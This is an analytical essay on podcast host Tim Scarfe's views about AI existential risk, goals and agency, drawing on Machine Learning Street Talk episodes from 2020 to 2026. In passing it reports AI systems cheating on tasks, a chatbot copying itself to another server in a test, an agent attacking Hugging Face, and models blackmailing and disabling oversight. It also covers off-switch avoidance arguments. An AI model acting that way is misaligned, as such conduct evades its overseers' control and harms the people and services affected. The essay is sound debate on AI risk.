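# Tim Scarfe's views on AI risk, agency and machine understanding

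## The show and Scarfe's first arguments about AI risk, 2020 to mid-2023

Tim Scarfe hosts Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST), a London-based interview show about artificial intelligence whose episodes often run past two hours. He has a doctorate in machine learning, and his guests are mostly researchers and philosophers. Some of them expect AI to threaten human survival, while others think that fear is confused. Scarfe has questioned both camps, but he is himself sceptical of most arguments for catastrophe and of the idea that chatbots understand what they write. In 2023, when he first took up the subject seriously, he objected mostly to the lack of evidence.

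### The show and who pays for it

Machine Learning Street Talk released its first episode, *Exploring Open-Ended Algorithms*, on 24 April 2020. In the episode notes, Scarfe, Connor Shorten and Yannic Kilcher, who each already ran a YouTube channel, announced a joint one and promised a weekly discussion. The episode covered POET, a method in which a program invents its own training problems along with the solutions. Keith Duggar, who has a doctorate from MIT, was one of four guests. An early description of the show lists Kilcher, Scarfe and Duggar as the channel's managers. Later, Scarfe and Duggar ran it together and Kilcher appeared regularly. Scarfe now runs it, and Duggar often joins him or conducts an interview alone.

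According to YesPress' company profile *Machine Learning Street Talk* (2026), the show is aimed at engineers and research scientists and has about 220,000 YouTube subscribers. Scarfe describes its editorial line as "We don't dumb things down." The interviews are free, and paying Patreon members also get extended episodes, ad-free videos, a private chat server and fortnightly calls with Scarfe and Duggar. A UK limited company has carried the show's name since May 2024, with Scarfe as director.

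The rest of the money comes from sponsors. In February 2022 Machine Learning Street Talk announced, in the notes to an interview with Yoshua Bengio, that it was sponsored by Weights and Biases, which makes software for machine-learning teams. A year later the main sponsor was Numerai, a hedge fund that crowdsources its trading models. According to the advertisement, Scarfe built such models himself. By 2026 some commercial ties had grown closer. The show disclosed that the chip company Normal Computing had paid the production and travel costs of an interview with one of its own staff. It also disclosed that it had made an episode on hidden goals in AI "in partnership with" Apollo Research, the safety organisation whose work the episode covered. The show said it kept full editorial control in both cases. Listeners may discount those two interviews a little, but the money does not all come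 from one side of the dispute about risk, and there is no sign that it shaped Scarfe's view.

### Existential risk and effective altruism

An existential risk (x-risk) is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A permanent worldwide tyranny might qualify even if it killed nobody, whereas a war that killed a billion people would not if the survivors were free to rebuild. Critics use the word *doomerism* for the belief that advanced AI will probably destroy humanity. They apply it loosely, since many of the people they call doomers put the probability well below one half but still consider the risk serious.

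Much of the research on such risks depends on effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the AI-risk researcher Ajeya Cotra accepted a similar definition as broadly reasonable, but added that the intellectual project of working out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time can stand on its own. The critics whom Scarfe invited mostly targeted the movement, its donors and the way it makes decisions, rather than this intellectual project. One of EA's most prominent donors had been Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022.

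ChatGPT came out the same month, and AI risk quickly became a regular topic on the show. The episode list of Machine Learning Street Talk (2022), which runs from December 2022 to July 2023, includes interviews with Connor Leahy, head of the AI safety company Conjecture, and Robert Miles, who explains AI safety on YouTube. The Miles episode was titled "There is a good chance this kills everyone". Leahy returned in June to debate the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach. Another episode covered the open letter that called for a six-month pause in advanced AI development. MLST's notes mention global competition as a difficulty for the pause but don't attribute the point to a speaker.

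### Cremer and Krawczuk on who should manage the risk

Machine Learning Street Talk's *#99* (2023), published on 5 February, was the first of these episodes to examine EA at length. Scarfe's guests were Carla Cremer, a researcher who had criticised EA in the magazine Vox after the fall of FTX, and Igor Krawczuk, a doctoral student in machine learning at the Swiss university EPFL. MLST summed up their joint case as saying that AI risk is an old problem of politics, power and control, with known solutions, but the two guests made rather different arguments.

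Cremer argued that EA had taken on risk management for the whole of humanity, and that nobody should trust a single organisation with that job without a good reason. She thought the collapse of FTX vindicated those who say that institutions, rather than the good character of individuals, have to keep excessive risk-taking in check. She wanted Open Philanthropy, then EA's largest funder, to pay for a new organisation that would study "epistemic mechanism design", the procedures by which a group pools what its members know and turns it into a decision. She granted that this would bring some bureaucracy, failure and waste. "Democratizing Risk", an earlier paper of hers, also argued that when scholars sort dangers into categories such as climate or biology, they miss some that fall between categories.

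Her preferred remedy was deliberative democracy, in which citizens discuss a question before deciding it. Near the end of the conversation, a guest who, from context, seems to be Cremer addressed the objection that ordinary people reason badly. She said that many human biases suit the environments people live in, and that a good procedure lets people with different biases exchange information. Algorithms could then help where deliberation falls short, because their biases differ from ours.

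Krawczuk doubted the risk itself and had drafted a position paper titled "Why I Do Not Worry About AGI Risk". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with the full range of human abilities.) Scarfe read out the draft's main claims. Krawczuk thought alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue what people want, was either not a problem or the same problem that politics already has under other names. One is the principal-agent problem, in which a person who acts on your behalf may serve himself instead. Another is social choice, the question of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. He also thought the danger of losing control of a human-level AI was neither plausible nor large enough to count as existential.

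He expected the future to be dull. He argued that new technologies bring lawsuits, regulation and long political debates, citing Europe's data-protection law, and that people who insist this time is different end up advertising the product. He also said the most competent researchers he knew saw only technical problems that small improvements would solve. This is weak evidence because it comes from his own laboratory, a bias he conceded.

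The guests' positions are in tension, which MLST's summary does not show. If the solutions are known, it is hard to see why Cremer needed a new organisation to look for them. Krawczuk's comparison with politics also has limits. Contracts, audits and courts restrain human agents because other people can observe and punish them, while the worry about very capable AI is that it might escape both observation and punishment. Someone could agree that alignment is a principal-agent problem and still think AI is the hardest case yet.

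EA was also less uniform than its critics sometimes implied. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, a post on the movement's forum, that he no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling. That book, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had done more than any other to spread the fear of runaway AI. But Garfinkel still ranked AI safety and AI governance as high priorities in the same post. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he reasoned that no way of improving the long-run future is certain to work, so a neglected field with plausible routes to doing good can be a better choice than the alternatives even if its best-known argument fails.

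This is a fair answer to Krawczuk, or at least to anyone who thinks refuting Bostrom would settle the matter. It is a much weaker answer to Cremer, whom Garfinkel was not addressing. Cremer wanted to change the movement's large decisions, and a movement can leave those to a few donors even if it tolerates dissent on its forum.

In Machine Learning Street Talk's *#99*, after summarising the Vox article, Scarfe stressed that the words were Cremer's and that he had no stake in EA himself. He then said he was intuitively sceptical of the movement, in which he found "an air of elitism and grandiosity" and "cult-like qualities that make me uneasy". An automatic transcript of the episode numbers the speakers instead of naming them, but these remarks come from the voice that introduces the guests, which must be Scarfe's, since he was the only interviewer.

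The remark is blunt, but it concerns the manner of a movement, and Scarfe offered it as an intuition, without an example. It has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, and Scarfe didn't claim it did. He went straight on to say that governance and the power of information were interesting topics to explore. He showed his sympathies when he likened Cremer to the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, a guest two days earlier, who saw the problem as one of laws and institutions more than superintelligence. He also included clips from people who disagreed, among them Leahy on alignment and Ethan Caballero, whom Scarfe called an "AGI scaling maximalist". Krawczuk's verdict on existential risk is not evidence of what Scarfe, his host, believed.

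The wariness of EA lasted at the show. In May 2026 Duggar interviewed Brad Carson, who heads a group that campaigns on AI policy, and MLST said in the show notes that it had learned of the group's EA-aligned funding after the recording.

### The Munk Debate commentary

By the summer of 2023 Scarfe was ready to judge the arguments for existential risk directly. On 22 June the Munk Debates held a debate in Toronto on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Max Tegmark of MIT and Yoshua Bengio of Mila in Montreal spoke in favour, and Yann LeCun of Meta and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute spoke against (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*, 2023). Before the debate, about two-thirds of the audience agreed with the motion.

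Ten days later Scarfe published a two-hour commentary with David Foster, who wrote the textbook *Generative Deep Learning*. The show notes to Machine Learning Street Talk's *Munk Debate on AI (Commentary)* paraphrase the conversation and credit most of the objections to both men, so they indicate what the pair agreed on but are a poor guide to Scarfe's wording.

Tegmark had argued that AI, unlike any earlier technology, has a "blast radius" wide enough to include all of humanity. Scarfe and Foster replied that he gave no credible explanation of how events would get from the systems of 2023 to extinction. Foster argued that nobody can infer a threat from speculation alone.

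They disputed what they took to be Bengio's premise, that machines would necessarily develop a desire for self-preservation and that this desire would endanger people. They saw no evidence of such desires or of human-like general intelligence in existing systems.

LeCun was on the side they preferred, and they were hard on him too. He was right, they thought, that AI remained narrow and far from human level. But he did not spell out what current systems lack, or why nobody should fear that superintelligence might arrive soon. This is the one objection in the notes that MLST credits to Scarfe by name: without such detail, he said, the discussion sank into "philosophy". (An odd complaint, perhaps, from a host who has given philosophers so much airtime.)

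Scarfe and Foster judged only Mitchell favorably. They agreed with her that stories of malevolent or misguided superintelligence are speculation, and that policy should rest on science and data. They also endorsed a stronger claim that talk of an imminent existential threat is harmful because it slows progress and frightens people away from the technology's benefits.

They didn't hold the debaters to quite the same standard. They faulted Tegmark for reasoning about future systems and LeCun for failing to do so, but let Mitchell argue only from the lack of evidence. One participant in an online discussion, *Did Bengio and Tegmark Lose a Debate About AI X-Risk*, complained that despite her demand for evidence, Mitchell herself had offered none for dismissing the worries of Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the field's leading scientists, as "ungrounded speculation".

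### Evidence about systems that do not yet exist

Scarfe and Foster concluded that no speaker had made an evidence-based case that *today's* AI poses an existential threat. The motion, however, was about research and development, and therefore about where the work is heading. A person could accept everything Scarfe and Foster said about the language models of 2023 and still vote for the motion.

The usual reply to people who demand present-day evidence is that they are asking for the impossible. Nobody can observe a system before somebody builds it, and if the first clear proof of an extinction risk is the extinction, the proof is useless. Machine Learning Street Talk made this argument in its 2024 notes to an interview with Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist with doubts about risk probabilities, writing that by the time the evidence is concrete, it may be too late. The same notes also give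 the counterargument that governments have to set priorities, and that they spend little on the existential risk of an alien invasion, though that too would be hard to observe in advance.

So a risk's being unobservable cannot count as evidence for it. Unlike the aliens, AI risk has indirect evidence behind it, because companies are openly trying to build more capable systems and outsiders can measure their progress. Another participant in the discussion of Bengio and Tegmark, who was more worried about groupthink, suggested treating every consideration as evidence of some kind and then arguing about its strength. That would have helped on stage in Toronto. On that approach, an extrapolation from current progress is still evidence, though weaker than an observed accident.

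The complaint about Tegmark is stronger than the general demand for evidence. It had support even among people who take x-risk seriously. A commenter on *Munk AI Debate: Confusions and Possible Cruxes* had found the debate extremely frustrating because the speakers in favour never explained, step by step, how the disaster would happen. One reply is that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without being able to name the winning moves. But this comparison assumes that AI will be that much stronger than its makers and that it will be playing against them. Both assumptions are in dispute, and a doubter may reasonably ask for specifics on each.

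The amount of evidence needed also depends on what it is meant to justify. Scarfe and Foster wanted extraordinary evidence before any restriction on policy or research. That seems right for a permanent ban but far too much for reporting rules or safety tests, which do little harm if the fear turns out to be baseless. A believer in x-risk can make the opposite mistake and argue that any restriction is justified because everyone's life is at stake.

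The commentary's picture of language models as narrow systems has dated, and an argument that rests on present limits weakens as models improve. In May 2026 Scarfe's guests included Beth Barnes and David Rein of METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete. That length had been rising steeply for years. Barnes and Rein also discussed models that could explain in conversation why a form of cheating was wrong, but cheated anyway when given a task. None of this amounts to a desire to survive, but it does mean that researchers can test some of the steps in an argument that AI could cause catastrophe on existing machines. Neither side in Toronto made much of this middle course.

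The premise that Scarfe and Foster attributed to Bengio is harder to test in this way, because people disagree about what a machine's "desire" for self-preservation would be. Many people who fear AI argue that a system doesn't need a survival instinct, because almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid being switched off. More data about the models of 2023 would not have answered that argument. Within months Scarfe was working on a different reply, that these goals are fictions.

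## The essay on goals and agency, winter 2023 to 2024

Scarfe set out that reply in *Agentialism and the Free Energy Principle*, the first essay in MLST's Substack newsletter. It dates from the winter of 2023 to 2024, since it discusses a December 2023 announcement by the AI company VERSES as recent news. The essay is about agency, a system's capacity to act on its own behalf and steer what happens next. Scarfe thought most AI researchers got agency wrong because they "think in goals", both when designing machines and when predicting human extinction.

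On LinkedIn he introduced the essay by asking why so many researchers expect explicit models of goals to lead to AGI if goals are "only an anthropomorphic instrumental fiction". The question draws on instrumentalism about goals, the view that goals are useful for predicting behaviour but don't exist inside a system. For example, you can correctly predict the heating by saying that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees, even though the thermostat contains no such desire. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance.

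Scarfe extended the doubt to humans. He cited the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, who found that infants interpret other people's actions as goal-directed from a very early age, and he concluded that goals are a basic category of human thought. He also pointed to carcinisation, the repeated evolution of a crab-like body in unrelated crustaceans. Evolution produces this seemingly planned result without a plan, and Scarfe suspected that human planning is not so different. He described planning as spread across many agents, their interactions and the information they share.

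The evidence from infants is weaker than it looks, because it shows only that people are disposed to see goals, and those goals could still be real. Infants also perceive solid objects early, and that is no reason to think objects are fictions.

### The free energy principle

Scarfe turned to the free energy principle to explain how behaviour can be purposeful without built-in purposes. The principle, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, is a mathematical account that treats systems that persist as if they acted to reduce surprise about their surroundings. Sanjeev Namjoshi, who wrote a textbook on the subject, later explained it on Machine Learning Street Talk using the example of body temperature. A living body keeps returning to a narrow range of temperatures because it would die outside that range. If it gets too hot, it receives sensations that are improbable under its model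 of itself, and it acts to bring them back to normal.

Surprise has an exact definition here. It is $-\log p(o)$, where $p(o)$ is the probability that the system's model gives to an observation $o$. With natural logarithms, an observation with a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of about 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of about 4.6. Calculating this is usually too hard, because it means adding up every hidden state of the world that could have caused the observation. Friston's proposal is that the system minimises a substitute, the variational free energy:

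$$F = \mathbb{E}_{q(s)}[\log q(s) - \log p(o,s)]$$

Here $s$ is the hidden state and $q$ is the system's current guess about it. $F$ is never lower than the surprise, so a system that reduces $F$ lowers an upper limit on its surprise. The gap between $F$ and the surprise shrinks as the guess improves.

The mathematics requires a boundary between the system and the world, which Friston calls a Markov blanket. The world affects the inside only through the system's sensory states, and the inside affects the world only through its active states. A stone also has such a boundary, so the principle covers both stones and people, and they differ in degree. Scarfe discussed "agential density", roughly how much a system regulates itself and its interactions with its surroundings, and he applied the idea to things without a body, such as markets, languages and cultures.

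Namjoshi conceded that the framework is a bit tautological, since a system that failed to keep its surprise down would not be around to be described. A commenter on *AI and Agency*, an interview with Friston, complained more harshly that the framework unifies things rhetorically but explains few mechanisms. This matters for Scarfe's use of the framework because we cannot use a description that fits everything that lasts to tell which of those things have goals in any stronger sense.

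Active inference applies the principle to the choice of actions. According to *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024), an agent of this kind minimises risk and ambiguity. Risk is roughly the distance between the outcomes it predicts and those it prefers, and ambiguity is how little it could learn from its observations about the state of the world. An agent that minimises both will explore as well as exploit what it knows, without its designers having to add a separate reward for curiosity.

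Scarfe preferred Friston's theory to the software based on it. He wrote that the theory was supposed to be "emergentist and greedy with no explicit planning", but practical versions looked to him much like reinforcement learning (training by reward) with several agents and explicit plans and goals. He accepted that this was probably the best way to make the calculations feasible, but asked what was lost by making the process so brittle.

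He had a point, because calculating risk requires somebody to specify which outcomes the agent prefers, and that amounts to giving it a goal. Friston and his colleagues have also put goals into the theory explicitly. An abstract reproduced in *Refinement of active inference agency ontology* describes agents as "driven by a preferred endpoint or goal". But the complaint is also awkward for Scarfe, because if the theorists most sympathetic to emergent goals need explicit ones to get anything working, explicit goals may be more than a human habit of speech.

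### Externalism, enactivism and VERSES

Scarfe was largely sympathetic to externalism, the view that thinking depends on, or partly consists of, things outside the head, such as tools, culture and other people. On this view, a mathematician working with pen and paper does some of the thinking on the page. Much work on the free energy principle emphasizes the model inside the agent more, though the principle's adherents disagree about this.

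Enactivism, the view that cognition arises from a living body acting in its environment, is even further from mainstream AI. Scarfe had interviewed one of its defenders, the computer scientist Mark Bishop, in 2022. Some enactivists reject Friston's principle because, they argue, its mathematics assumes a steady state, whereas living things are shaped by their particular histories. Scarfe shared the enactivists' interest in physical processes but did not hold that intelligence requires life, because he accepted that an extremely detailed simulation of matter might also produce it.

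He also thought that supporters of the free energy principle tended to be libertarians and that enactivists tended towards the far left, which made him, a centrist, rather isolated. This observation is based on people he had met and has no bearing on who is right.

Machine Learning Street Talk's *DOES AI HAVE AGENCY?*, released as a podcast on 7 January 2024, featured Friston and Riddhi Pitliya, an Oxford doctoral student who worked with him at VERSES. The show notes describe agency as a natural consequence of minimising surprise, particularly when organisms *appear* to plan many steps ahead. They also list several of the essay's references, including carcinisation and Kenneth Stanley's argument that ambitious goals can hinder discovery.

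The essay criticised VERSES, the guests' employer. OpenAI had promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to assist it instead. VERSES publicly invoked that promise in December 2023, and Scarfe called the move "at best a cynical PR stunt and at worst AGI grifting". He thought VERSES used "AGI" to mean an ecosystem of people and machines, while OpenAI meant an autonomous system that outperforms people at valuable work.

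### From goals to existential risk

The essay criticized two of Nick Bostrom's ideas. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence "could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal", as he wrote in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The second, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. In the standard example, a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't make them while it is off.

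Scarfe's argument against them runs roughly as follows:

1. Goals are a human way of describing behaviour, and nothing inside a system has to correspond to them.
2. Whatever does produce purposeful behaviour emerges from physical processes, and so does intelligence. Scarfe thought the two were "likely to be entangled in an extremely complex fashion".
3. It is therefore a mistake to treat intelligence and goals as separate parts that a designer could combine at will, or to deduce from an abstract goal what else a system would seek.
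4. A dangerous agent would have to reproduce much of this physical complexity. Computational shortcuts would not do, so such an agent is harder to build and further off than people fear.

Scarfe starts by denying that goals are real and then explains where they come from. He can probably escape the contradiction by saying that the patterns of behaviour are real, and that the fiction is a statement of purpose stored inside the machine. But then it matters a great deal whether Bostrom's argument depends on the patterns or on the stored statement.

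The example of a chess engine suggests that Bostrom needs only the patterns of behaviour. The engine scores positions and searches for moves that lead to better ones. It will take your queen whether or not it "really" wants to win. You can also predict its moves well by supposing that it wants to win, which is what an instrumentalist says goals are good for. Bostrom's warnings are predictions about behaviour, so someone can agree with Scarfe that goals are fictions and still find the warnings just as alarming.

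The claim that goals and intelligence are entangled is a more serious objection. The chess engine seems to count against it, because a programmer can reverse the sign of the score and the engine will use the same search to try to lose. Scarfe could answer that this is the brittle sort of program he was complaining about, since its designers wrote its goal separately and it can only play chess. A large neural network has no separately written goal, and training shapes its abilities and its tendencies at the same time. This is plausible, and a good reason not to assume that developers could simply choose a superintelligence's goal.

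Goals that emerge along with intelligence aren't necessarily safe. Human intelligence and human goals arose together through a long physical process, and humans still drove the dodo to extinction. Scarfe would also need to show that such goals tend to be compatible with human survival.

Entanglement also doesn't refute orthogonality as Bostrom stated it. He wrote "in principle", so his claim is about which minds are possible and leaves open which ones companies are likely to build. Even if every AI trained on human writing turned out kind, a clever and cruel one would still be possible. Orthogonality means that a sufficiently intelligent machine won't necessarily become good. It isn't evidence that AI probably *will* have alien goals, and Scarfe's objection works well against people who treat it that way.

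Instrumental convergence is partly a claim about likelihood. Bostrom inferred that certain means are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Geoffrey Hinton went further in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), saying that an agent able to create subgoals "will realize that it needs to survive" to achieve the goals people gave it. The magazine's writer had asked about Hinton's story of a chatbot that copied itself to another server, and was not persuaded. In the test behind the story, the chatbot was told to pursue its goal at all costs and was given explicit information about how it might copy itself.

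The chess engine is a more useful example for the sceptics. The philosopher Maarten Boudry points out that an engine relentlessly pursues checkmate, but only within the game. It doesn't try to acquire a faster processor or guard its power cable, though both would help it win, because neither is part of the game. Pursuing a goal relentlessly is evidently not enough to make a system preserve itself; the system must also plan in a world that includes its own off switch.

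Scarfe had discussed the instrumentalist view of goals with Connor Leahy, but the clearest reply from people worried about AI risk is *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares focuses on whether a system acts as though it wants things, which is a matter of degree. He argues that the more a system's success depends on making long plans and revising them when something unexpected happens, the more consistently it will steer the world towards particular outcomes. An engineer who wants an AI to run a year-long project is therefore asking for a system that gets around obstacles, which could include human attempts to stop it.

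Soares supported this with the example of humans, who ended up with goals they keep finding new ways to pursue. Boudry answers that evolution gave living things goals tied to their own survival, whereas engineers give machines assigned tasks. But an assigned task can also give a machine a reason to plan around an off switch, so the difference in origin is a weaker objection to the comparison with humans than Boudry suggests.

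Scarfe also claims that real agency needs physical complexity. *On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) defends a similar position, tying sophisticated agency to analog computation that cannot outlive its hardware. It also questions whether the essence of agency is self-preservation above all else. But it concludes that giving AI good values makes sense only if AI can value things at all. If Scarfe is right about digital machines, his argument removes the fear of their agency but also rules out giving them good values. And a machine may not need real agency to do harm. A commenter on *Decomposing agency capabilities without desires* accepted that AI systems which people build and maintain are tools rather than full agents in Friston's sense, but still thought they could be extremely dangerous.

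### Language models and search

Scarfe also held that large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting neural networks behind chatbots, have no agency. He saw them as extensions of their users. An expert can steer the model and filter out its mistakes, while a beginner may not notice them. He compared using an LLM to exploring the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly detailed mathematical picture. The formula fixes the whole picture, but a person decides where to zoom in.

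This was a fair description of the chatbots of 2023, which waited for a prompt and stopped after answering. It fits less well now that companies run such models in a loop, with tools, for hours. Externalism may count against Scarfe here, because if agency depends on connections to tools, culture and other people, an LLM gains some of what it lacked whenever a company connects it to them.

Shane Legg of Google DeepMind had suggested that combining an LLM with a search towards a goal might produce new knowledge. Scarfe called the idea "preposterous". He argued that such a system only recombines what it has within a relatively tiny, predefined space, whereas new knowledge is inventive. But searching a predefined space can still produce something surprising. Every proof that anyone will ever write is a string of symbols from a fixed alphabet, and the difficulty is finding the right string. Scarfe's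 remark about limits on computation is therefore the stronger part of his argument, though it makes the matter one of degree, and AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had long failed to prove.

Scarfe later became less certain about agency. Talking to Namjoshi on Machine Learning Street Talk, when Claude 3.5 was a leading model, he said that LLMs clearly don't have agency as people do. But he could see a future in which people simply treat them as having it, and said this was starting to "creep up on me". He also reasoned that if very different physical processes can produce the same large-scale behaviour, there is presumably an abstract form of intelligence that could run on computers within our lifetimes. That is hard to reconcile with the essay, where he had dismissed computational shortcuts.

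By January 2026 he was leaning back towards the view that agents are physical. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *Dr. Jeff Beck* (2026), he told Beck, a researcher who works with Friston's principle, about his intuition that things embedded in the physical world are likelier to be agents. He said of mere code running on a machine that it "kind of feels like that can't be an agent". Beck agreed that agents must be physical, and said that a computer model might predict an agent's actions perfectly without being one. Such a model could still be dangerous, because if it perfectly predicts what a dangerous agent would do, it needs only a connection to the world to do the same.

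Beck also proposed a way to decide when to call something an agent. Nobody can tell from behaviour alone whether a chess program plans ahead or follows an enormous table of responses. But if the table would need a vast number of parameters and a model of a planner would need about 40, Beck would choose the planner and call the program an agent. Scarfe added that a recording of an agent's actions has lost its agency, because agency has something to do with considering other possibilities. A recording of a won chess game, for example, becomes useless as soon as the opponent plays a different move. This view is surprisingly close to that of Soares, who also looks at what a system does when circumstances change.

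### Misbehaviour by AI agents

In 2026 an AI agent attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and Boudry thinks the case supports the sceptics. He says there is no evidence that the agent resisted being shut down, and the attack ended when the site's security team stepped in. This counts against a general drive for self-preservation in current agents, but it is less reassuring about later ones, because an agent that cannot prevent its own shutdown has little reason to try.

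A person who denies that AI systems have goals can accept every detail of this. The agent had an assigned task, and nothing in Boudry's account shows that it had a goal of its own, let alone a wish to survive. The attack didn't depend on its having one. Scarfe may call "it was trying to finish the task" a useful fiction, but Hugging Face still had to deal with the attack.

*Goals Without Authors*, from Yoshua Bengio's AI safety organisation LawZero, attributes several kinds of misbehaviour, including blackmail and disabling oversight, to what it calls implicit agency, meaning agent-like behaviour that nobody designed. This is close to Scarfe's idea that goals emerge, but LawZero draws the opposite lesson, since a goal that nobody wrote down is harder to inspect or remove. The evidence for a single root cause is not yet strong. Some of the models in LawZero's examples were told to achieve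 a goal "at all costs", so it's difficult to say how much of their ruthlessness emerged and how much came from the instructions.

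## Guests and questions on risk and intelligence, 2024 and 2025

Governments have to decide how seriously to take the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, whether or not machines really have goals. In July 2024 Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) put that question to Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral student in computer science at Princeton. The interview, *Sayash Kapoor* (2024), was the first of thirteen from the machine-learning conference ICML, and the show framed it around the lack of consensus among researchers.

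### Kapoor and the probability of doom

Kapoor and his colleague Arvind Narayanan had just published an essay titled "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy". They argued that a government needs to justify a probability with reasons that skeptics can check. An insurer can point to past fires in similar houses, and an astronomer can use the laws of motion to work out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. But there are no past extinctions caused by AI to count, and no theory of AI can predict one the way the laws of motion can predict an asteroid impact. Forecasters are left with their personal judgement, and expressing it as a percentage doesn't make it more reliable.

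A good track record doesn't help much either, because the usual ways of grading forecasters barely penalize mistakes about rare events. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose the true chance of some disaster is 0.1% and a forecaster says 1%. She has overstated it tenfold, but her expected score is worse by only $(0.01-0.001)^2 = 0.000081$. Giving a fair coin a 50.9% chance of heads would worsen her expected score by the same amount.

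The obvious reply is that a government can't avoid estimating the risk. If it does nothing, it is acting as though the risk were small or the remedies useless. The estimate can be very rough, though. If a measure costs $C$ and removes a fraction $r$ of the risk of a disaster with cost $L$, it is worth having when the probability $p$ of the disaster satisfies

$$p > \frac{C}{rL}$$

Suppose we value eight billion lives at a million dollars each, and a testing rule that costs a billion dollars would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction. The rule pays for itself if the probability of extinction is above about one in 800,000, so a minister who accepts those figures doesn't have to decide whether the probability is 1% or 10%.

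But the same calculation justifies spending a trillion dollars if the probability is above one in 800. When the possible loss is that large, it justifies almost any precaution. This is one of the "perils of utility maximisation", the subject of a chapter in the interview. The fraction $r$ is also at least as uncertain as $p$, since nobody has measured how much a given rule would reduce the risk, and some rules might increase it. I think this is the better argument for Kapoor's side. The reply shows that governments need some sense of how big the risk is, but not that a published probability of doom should settle policy.

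Kapoor and Narayanan preferred policies that would do some good across a wide range of estimates. In November 2026 Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which takes a position between expecting superintelligence to remake society and defending the status quo. They called AI transformative and took seriously the prospect of it automating AI research, without assuming that this would lead to superintelligence. But they argued that the speed of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also called societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. A hospital that can keep working when its computers fail is better off whether a rogue AI, a criminal or a bad software update caused the failure.

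This position is more careful than the one Scarfe took with David Foster in 2023, when both men wanted extraordinary evidence before any restriction. Kapoor objects to one kind of number and leaves room for rules that don't depend on it. Only about 12 of the interview's 50 minutes were on existential risk, while about 20 were on AI agents and how to test them, which is closer to Kapoor's own research.

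### Leahy, Hendrycks and the case for caution

Connor Leahy, who had already appeared on Machine Learning Street Talk several times, returned in early 2024 to debate the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who uses the pseudonym "Beff Jezos". Verdon founded effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement whose supporters want technology to advance faster. The show's notes to the debate called Leahy "the world's second-most famous AI doomer".

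In April the show released interviews from the day of the debate. Machine Learning Street Talk's *Connor Leahy* includes about seven minutes on agency and ten on entropy, life and morality. There is also a conversation about "externalised cognition" with Daniel Clothiaux, Leahy's colleague. Agency and externalism were the main subjects of the essay Scarfe had published that winter, so his interests probably influenced what they discussed, although Leahy and Clothiaux may have raised some of these topics. MLST wrote in the notes, "We seek diverse views on the channel."

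Verdon came back in July 2025, but this time Maxwell Ramstead interviewed him, so the questions aren't evidence of Scarfe's views. Verdon wanted to "grow civilization", which he measured by energy use and innovation, and he warned against slowing down out of fear. This is an odd measure to offer people who are worried about extinction, because machines could use more energy every year after the last human had died. Verdon also spoke of merging humans with AI and of "smart constraints" on growth. Those constraints would have to protect people, because his measure of growth doesn't depend on human survival.

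Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made the fullest case for caution in these two years. In August 2025 he discussed *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper he wrote with former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI. He thought AI should be compared to nuclear technology, which is very useful but could also cause a catastrophe, rather than to electricity or the internet.

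He argued against an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. According to Machine Learning Street Talk's summary of his reasons, a government couldn't keep the project secret because satellites would see the heat from its data centres. Rivals would then rush to start their own projects, and could also sabotage the American one by corrupting its training data or attacking its power supply.

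From this Hendrycks derived Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modelled on nuclear mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the world with AI must expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, so it has less reason to try. He believed this deterrence already exists. He wanted to supplement it with controls on advanced chips, to keep them from terrorists and rogue states, and with competition over who makes best use of *existing* AI. He argued that the chip controls could work because the most advanced chips are now harder to make than enriched uranium.

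The comparison with nuclear deterrence is flawed because MAIM requires a government to strike first, whereas under mutual assured destruction governments threaten to retaliate for an attack everybody can see. The project it strikes may be years from success, and the government has to guess how far along it is. A satellite can find a hot data centre but not a better algorithm running inside it. If the government guesses wrong, it may start the conflict the policy was meant to prevent.

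Still, Scarfe's essay doesn't answer this argument for existential risk. The essay is a critique of the idea that machines have goals of their own, whereas MAIM is mostly about what governments want and fear. A reader could accept the whole essay and also agree with Hendrycks that a race is dangerous.

Two months earlier, Hendrycks had taken part in a two-hour debate with Gary Marcus and Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI and become one of its critics, gave 2028 as his median date for AGI, based on trends in computing power. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, replied that the field hadn't solved basic problems he had described in a 2001 book. One chapter of the debate was titled "Current AI Can't Play Chess Reliably", and a later one covered whether tools could fill such gaps.

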